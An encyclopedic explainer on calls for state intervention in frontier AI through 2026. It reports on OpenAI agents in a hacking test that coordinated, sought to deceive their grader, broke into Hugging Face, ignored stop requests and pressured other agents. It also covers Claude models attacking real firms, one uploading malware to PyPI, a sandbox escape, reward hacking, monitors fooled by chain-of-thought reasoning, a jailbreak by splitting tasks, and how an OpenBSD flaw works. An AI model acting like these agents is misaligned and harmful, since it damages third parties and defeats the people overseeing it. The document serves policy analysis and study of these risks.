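# Calls for state intervention in advanced AI development: forms, justifications and reception

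## What state intervention in AI development means and how the calls for it grew

State intervention in AI development means a government using legal or ownership power to decide who may build or release the most advanced AI systems, how fast, and whether anyone may do so at all. Campaigners and researchers have called for it since early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and companies that build these systems have called for versions of it for almost as long. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on their own industry within hours of one another. The US Congress had not yet passed a law imposing such limits.

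### The companies and the terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and very few organisations can train one. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. In the commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026), Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate and that Chinese developers are too far behind to take the lead during an American slowdown. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) suggests a narrower gap, putting the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best public American models.

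A government can intervene in most frontier AI development by giving orders to a few companies, which is more practical than intervening in an industry with many developers. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, or weights, and ordering the developer to withdraw a model does not remove the copies.

For some years people used AI models mainly to produce text or images on request. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, with little human direction, using software tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example from OpenAI in which a group of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the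 program that graded their performance. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system, whether or not the system has a will of its own.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It is "full" when no human takes part, but people in the debate do not always distinguish the full version from the partial one. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the process was starting across the industry, meaning that AI was increasingly able to build its own next generation. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who sponsors a bill to ban superintelligence, used the phrase for models that build better versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The difference matters when drafting a law. Models already write most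 of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so a ban on the partial version would affect everyday work at every developer, while a ban on the full version might currently affect very little.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across most intellectual work, but the people who want to restrict it set different thresholds. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) uses the word for systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that at least equals people in every cognitive field. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, sets the threshold at outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks, as worded in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).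 The bill that Casar wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders also covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, however it performs elsewhere. According to MeriTalk's summary, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill even includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system as good as a competent professional in most fields might meet the definition in that summary but would fall well short of OpenAI's.

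The US government has added to the confusion. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Agencies must make the change wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In US official documents since then, "super intelligence" can mean any AI.

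### Three questions that separate intervention from other rules

"Regulation" of AI can mean anything from a duty to publish a document to a prison sentence for training a model. A measure is state intervention if it governs the building, release or ownership of advanced AI, a public body can compel developers to comply, and those that refuse are punished.

A government can control AI development at several stages, starting with the supply of chips. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, so a government that rations them or restricts their export decides who can train one. It can also control the training itself, the developer's internal use of a finished model, or the model's release to customers. Ownership differs from these controls because an owner makes the decisions at every stage.

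Internal use is the least familiar of these, but it is worth including because a rule that applies only at release comes too late for dangers that arise earlier. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how the US government might run AI development itself, lists several such dangers. A thief could steal the weights of a model that only the developer's staff use, or the staff could misuse the model. A sufficiently powerful model could copy its own weights out of the company's hardware even before training ends.

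Hastings-Woodhouse also describes how a government could control frontier AI development through computing power, without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The US government might use it to take up so much computing power that nobody outside a state project could train a frontier model. Whether the Act would allow this without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

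The power to compel can lie with a legislature, an executive, a court or a treaty body, and these differ most in speed. A legislature has to pass a statute, and a treaty body has no authority until states agree to grant it. A court can order a company to stop, but usually only after somebody shows a breach of existing law. An executive that already holds the necessary powers can act within hours. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that Anthropic received a US export-control directive at 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was disabling two models for all users. The directive concerned only access by foreign nationals, but it was still state intervention because a binding government order took two commercial models off the market.

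Punishments range from fines to prison. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and require federal approval before deployment, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Proposals for intervention take a few recurring forms. Under prior approval, also called licensing, nobody may train, use or release a model until a public authority, or a body it recognises, has cleared it. Pacing deliberately slows gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. A pause halts the training or release of more capable models temporarily, while a prohibition halts it indefinitely or until stated conditions are met. Nationalisation puts a private company or its assets under state ownership or direct state control.

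Most American law on frontier AI so far requires developers to disclose information but leaves the decision to build with them, so it stops short of all these forms. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to notify the government, outline how it would reduce the hazards, and share the results of tests for biological and cyber dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development, and notes that it did not require companies to run any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

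US state laws now provide the baseline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). These obligations are legally binding, but a developer can meet them by publishing, reporting and submitting to audits, however powerful the model it then trains.

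A voluntary pledge can set the same requirements as a statute without being legally binding. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to work with outside auditors, much as Illinois will require by law, but Business Standard notes that the Accord lets them choose the testing method and appoints no common auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

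An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is harder to classify. It invites developers to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes a clause stating that this section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order still sets up classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency and a government-managed review window. This is cooperation rather than intervention as long as developers can decline without penalty. But a later statute could make it compulsory with few additions, so the order is closer to prior approval than its wording suggests.

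### From the pause letter to the appeals of November 2026

The calls reached a wide public on 22 March 2023 with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number 31,810, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium as a fallback. They did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful" or name a penalty. They cited human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos as technologies that society had already held back. They also quoted OpenAI's remark that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power for new models,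 and said that this point had come.

No such pause followed. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models of the day were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way, and that studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair objection to the technical half of the plan, but the signatories also wanted new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large stocks of computing power, none of which had to wait for better models.

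OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, on 22 May 2023, two months after the letter. They suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or the developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability. They also proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make it law.

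The three founders limited their proposal. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and the authority would deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. The founders rejected an outright stop because they thought it would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. Their proposal was incomplete, since it did not say what would happen to a company or country that refused inspection.

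On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Future of Life Institute issued a new demand, shorter and harsher than its earlier one. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the businessman Richard Branson and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute later listed 134,015. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports the work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition better than the public one, because without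 strong public support the prohibition would stand even if every expert thought the technology safe. The statement does not name anyone to judge whether either condition is met, or to enforce the prohibition in the meantime.

Between 2023 and 2026, AI models went from answering questions to acting as agents that can carry out long tasks, including attacks on computer systems. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to MeriTalk.

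Events moved quickly in 2026. The June order and the export-control directive came ten days apart. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and Altman agreed with it within hours. Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September, and the Accord followed on the 29th. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that calls from outside the companies also multiplied, with one of the field's founding researchers arguing in October for treating AI like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

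The appeals of 30 November differed in what they sought, and only Amodei's plainly asked a legislature to compel developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt to development but outlined principles for legislation, and VandeHei and Allen report that he would let the government block training or releases. OpenAI asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for proof of safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. It presented these as standards for developers to share and named no authority to enforce them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI.

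## The argument from autonomous agents and self-improving AI

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that summer a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both reasons are part of the loss-of-control argument for state intervention. Its premises are that AI agents have already acted against their instructions, that capability is growing faster than alignment (the work of making AI behave as intended), that a more capable system with the same faults could do catastrophic harm, and that nobody can rely on companies to hold back on their own. The conclusion is that the state must act. The evidence that agents have disobeyed is much better than the evidence for the other premises.

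### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a hidden string of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers cut off from the internet and from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking.

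The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They found that an unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, powered the rest.

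Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in a software store that all the sandboxes shared, and other agents answered it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

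Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They then spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader, because some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

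The search led the agents to Hugging Face. On 10 July, one found and shared 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used the credentials and previously unknown weaknesses in the company's software to start running commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI says the agents mainly wanted to look up solutions, while METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution.

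The agents also organised themselves. One with a large budget of computing time sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group information. Amodei was referring to this behaviour when he compared the agents to a fanatically devoted collective, although the phrase exaggerates their unity. OpenAI found agents blocking one another's work and ignoring requests to stop. Some recognised the activity as hacking and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

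According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of the server units that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal.

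Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems itself, shutting the agents out on 13 July, and reported the intrusion publicly on the 16th. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on the 21st. Most of the agents had stopped running long before then. A large share of them had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why.

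OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity crashed the software store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the board, and resumed testing three days later.

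METR's account has gaps too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the research model and covered nothing after 13 July. The transcripts were so long that the team left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators caught it adopting the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

### Incidents at other developers

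OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests, and a wider search found a fourth case, from January. The same outside testing company, Irregular, had built all the tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

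According to Anthropic's July account, the most serious impact came when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised at some point in all four runs of this test that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems installed the software during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6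 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Each Claude instance worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned whether Meta had adequate containment and monitoring. Meta said that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular replied that this was the fault Anthropic had already reported, and that the model had neither escaped a sandbox nor done anything sophisticated. In *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*,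 the software developer Willison (2026) records that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May while Irregular was testing it. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

### Careless testing or disobedient agents

A sceptic can accept all of this but argue that it shows little about AI because the companies were negligent. On this view, they told models to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and failed to check the network connection. The record supports much of this. When OpenAI later tested how readily its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's existing monitoring system was not running on the July tests. OpenAI says the system would otherwise have alerted the security team more than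 a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Anthropic at first took much the same view of its own cases. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September after running experiments on the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI attack and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

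Carelessness explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked those systems after seeing signs that they were real. The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* accepts both. The OpenAI case is harder to blame on confusion, because the agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness, and METR found that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined anyway.

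Some agents have broken into systems while doing ordinary work, which weakens the objection that hacking tests invite hacking. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a non-public part of a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that its task was to find information about public spending on medicines. The agent saw aggregate statistics and file names but no personal records. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in May that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to break out of its sandbox to fetch them. Before the Hugging Face attack became public, METR had also documented 44 incidents in which developers' internal agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent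 root-cause investigations* reports that these included sandbox escapes and invented results.

None of this evidence shows how often such behaviour occurs in products with their safeguards on, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour it found is unlikely in ordinary use. But a developer has to train and test a model before those safeguards are in place, and that period becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

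### Recursive self-improvement and the pace of alignment

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop. A model helps researchers write code, run experiments and produce training data, so they can build the next model sooner or build a better one in the same time. That model then helps more with its successor. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this loop. The most familiar evidence from developers is that models now write most of the developers' code.

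That figure is a limited guide to how much AI speeds up development. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding takes 40% of the time needed to develop a model and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long, so it runs about 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would only raise this to about 1.7. The rest of the time is spent choosing experiments, waiting for chips to finish training runs and judging the results. Large gains depend on AI taking over more of that work.

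In the full version, the result depends on how much each generation shortens the work on the next. If the first took 12 months and each later one took 80% as long as its predecessor, any number of generations would fit into five years. But if improvements became harder to find as fast as the models got better at finding them, each generation would take as long as the last. A shortage of chips could have the same effect.

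METR's investigation happens to show that in August 2026 AI agents could make researchers much faster but could not replace them. GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which METR says people could not have done in the time. But the agents also overlooked a large part of the data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their mistakes. Later models may do better.

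The self-improvement loop matters to the loss-of-control argument mainly because alignment might not speed up with it. A flawed model could also pass its faults on to its successors, for example by generating their training data. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's research model might have affected public models in this way.

Evidence suggests that training can make alignment worse. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent that finds a way to cheat gets the same reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more frequent as the run went on.

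Newer models have behaved much better in one test, though. Anthropic built a hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, those two models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

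Capability and alignment have no common unit, so nobody can show directly that one is growing faster than the other. It is more practical to test whether developers notice dangerous behaviour before it causes trouble. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that its models had faults this severe, and OpenAI saw the signs but did not understand them. Monitoring may not make up for these failures for long. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. One new Anthropic monitor would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also says that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December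 2026) that such models are becoming harder to oversee.

### The forecast of an internet-wide botnet

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He does not predict that this will happen.

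The forecast assumes that capability keeps growing about as fast as it did in the summer while misalignment does not change. The assumption about misalignment is doubtful over such a short period, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their training and monitoring in response to the incidents. The forecast also assumes that agents escape again. OpenAI now requires monitoring of every test and training run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Other developers may be less careful, and OpenAI expects many of their models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

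A "persistent" botnet would also have to outlive a shutdown, so its agents would need to keep running on computers that the developer does not control. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that the July agents managed this. Those agents ran inside OpenAI's own tests, and the attack faded when most of the runs ended. Agents in a persistent botnet would also have to break into many kinds of systems faster than defenders, who can use AI too, could repair them.

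Agents could have a reason to build such a thing even if their goal were trivial, because control of many computers is useful for almost any goal. The July agents were trying to pass a test. Their main coordinator saw Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the test's targets, and seems to have dropped the idea when other agents found no connection. But OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

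For these reasons, one cannot predict a catastrophe by scaling up the damage at Hugging Face. But the small amount of damage is also a poor measure of the danger. Within about two days of finding the credentials, agents obtained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. What they did with that access depended on the goals they happened to be pursuing, and they did no more partly because so many runs ended at the same time, which may have been luck.

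Amodei's more general claim, that a more capable group with similar misalignment could cause catastrophic damage, does not depend on the botnet or the date. The claim is plausible, and the July incident makes it more so. The estimate of 6–12 months is a personal judgement, and these incidents provide too little evidence to confirm or refute it. The timing still matters for policy because a legislature can wait for better evidence if it has ten years, but not if it has only one.

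### Why companies might not act alone

The danger, even if real, would not justify state intervention if the companies could deal with it themselves. They have taken some steps. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic searched for incidents that it could have left undiscovered. It also agreed to let METR investigate, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

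But these steps came after the harm, and each company decided for itself how much to reveal. OpenAI learned in August that its agent had entered the Medicare site but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Google knew of the Gemini intrusions in July and, as Willison notes, said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked about them. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's inquiry and restricted its scope. METR acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders influenced its editing, though it stands by its findings.

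Competition is the deeper problem because a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden and may lose customers to a rival that does not. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and need government support. This is a reason for the state to help even if every company wants to be careful.

Existing law might still be enough. Many countries already prohibit breaking into computers, and a company that had to pay for the damage would test its models more carefully. Australia's government has set up a task force to examine whether OpenAI's agents broke the law and whether the law suits AI agents at all, ITPro reports. Laws against hacking often depend on intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended these intrusions. A civil claim for negligence doesn't require intent, but the victim has to know about the intrusion. At an Australian parliamentary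 hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents.

Liability therefore depends on compulsory reporting, and Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would welcome it. Liability also works badly against the catastrophe Amodei describes, because no company could pay hundreds of billions of dollars in damages and a penalty imposed afterwards would not restore control.

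The 2026 incidents support some interventions much better than others. The case for rules on reporting and containment follows almost directly from these events, whether one blames the models or the people testing them. The case for a compulsory slowdown also depends on the claim that alignment cannot keep up with AI development, for which the evidence is suggestive but mixed. An approval system that applied only when a company wanted to release a model would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

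## The argument from AI-enabled cyberattacks and other misuse

Control over a model's release matters much more when the danger is misuse, meaning that a person directs the model to do harm. Better training might have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they went beyond their instructions. But a model that helps a criminal hack a hospital may be doing what its user asked, so the remedies for misuse depend on who can use the model and which requests it refuses.

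Criminals and spies were already using AI models in cyberattacks in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes an extortionist who let Claude choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. That September, hackers backed by the Chinese state used Claude to try to collect user names and passwords from about 30 organisations, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by dividing the attack into small tasks and presenting the work as innocent.

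Supporters of intervention argue that AI models can now carry out serious attacks, and that once a model is released, attackers can use it before defenders have fixed the weaknesses it finds. The victims have no say in the release, and the developer pays for only part of the damage. They conclude that a public authority, rather than the developer alone, should decide when such a model is released.

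### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and open-source programmers, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that access was limited because the model could, when a user directed it to, find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. On a set of Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

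In a simple setup, the researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model in parallel, each starting from a different file, and had a final copy check whether the reported flaws were real and important. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training made similar requests in the evening and had a complete exploit by morning.

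One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A computer receiving data over the internet reports which numbered pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code did not check where a reported range began, so an attacker could name a starting point about 2^31 positions from the true one. At that distance, the arithmetic for comparing positions overflowed, and the system treated the point as both before the gap and after everything received so far. It deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. The thousand runs that uncovered this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

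Finding flaws in a program is only part of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested much of the rest on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It also solved 73% of separate expert-level hacking tasks, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. In May, AISI reported 6 successes in 10 attempts on the same network, and 3 in 10 on a simulated industrial control system on which the model had failed in April, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

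AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but that whether it could attack well-defended ones was unknown. The flaws Anthropic found were in real software, though, and human experts who reviewed 198 of the reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The first premise is well supported, at least for poorly defended targets.

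### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A large share of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. In one, a server that runs out of memory can stop halfway through recording a visitor's request. When PHP cleans up, it may treat the unfinished record as valid, which an attacker can exploit.

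The PHP flaws had existed for many years. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz, who said that proving the flaws were exploitable took a chain of steps at the limit of human experts' ability, and that frontier AI models had made this much easier. Wiz, another security firm called Calif, and a team at OpenAI found the flaws together and worked with the maintainers to repair them. But the details leaked on 20 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*, and the maintainers had to publish a day early. About 884,000 internet-facing machines were then running PHP 8.1 or older, versions that no longer receive regular updates.

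Reports disagree about what happened next. IBTimes UK says the leaked attack tool worked and cites a security firm that had confirmed several incidents. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*, a Czech report from 26 October, says the early tools did not work and that the first confirmed success was an attack on a researcher's decoy servers. No one had reported mass exploitation by then, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, October 2026).

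The episode therefore gives only partial support to the premise that attackers benefit first. AI helped defenders find the flaws, and most of the feared damage had not appeared in the first five days. But a leak ended the defenders' head start, and the precautions were disruptive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix immediately. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

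### Which cryptography the 2026 findings affect

Cryptography is harder to repair than a web server because many organisations have to replace the same method in compatible ways. AI systems found weaknesses in several methods in 2026, and rumours confused these methods with one another. The most important distinction is between cryptography in general use today, such as RSA, and "post-quantum" methods, designed to resist future quantum computers.

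| Announced | Developer | Cryptography concerned | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic | HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a version of the common cipher AES with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10 | None on systems in use |
| Early November | Google DeepMind | RSA with outdated 1,024-bit keys | Some forgeries and bulk code-breaking become cheaper |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards | None at the key sizes people use |
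| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Unnamed methods that now protect the internet | No immediate threat, but users should replace them sooner |

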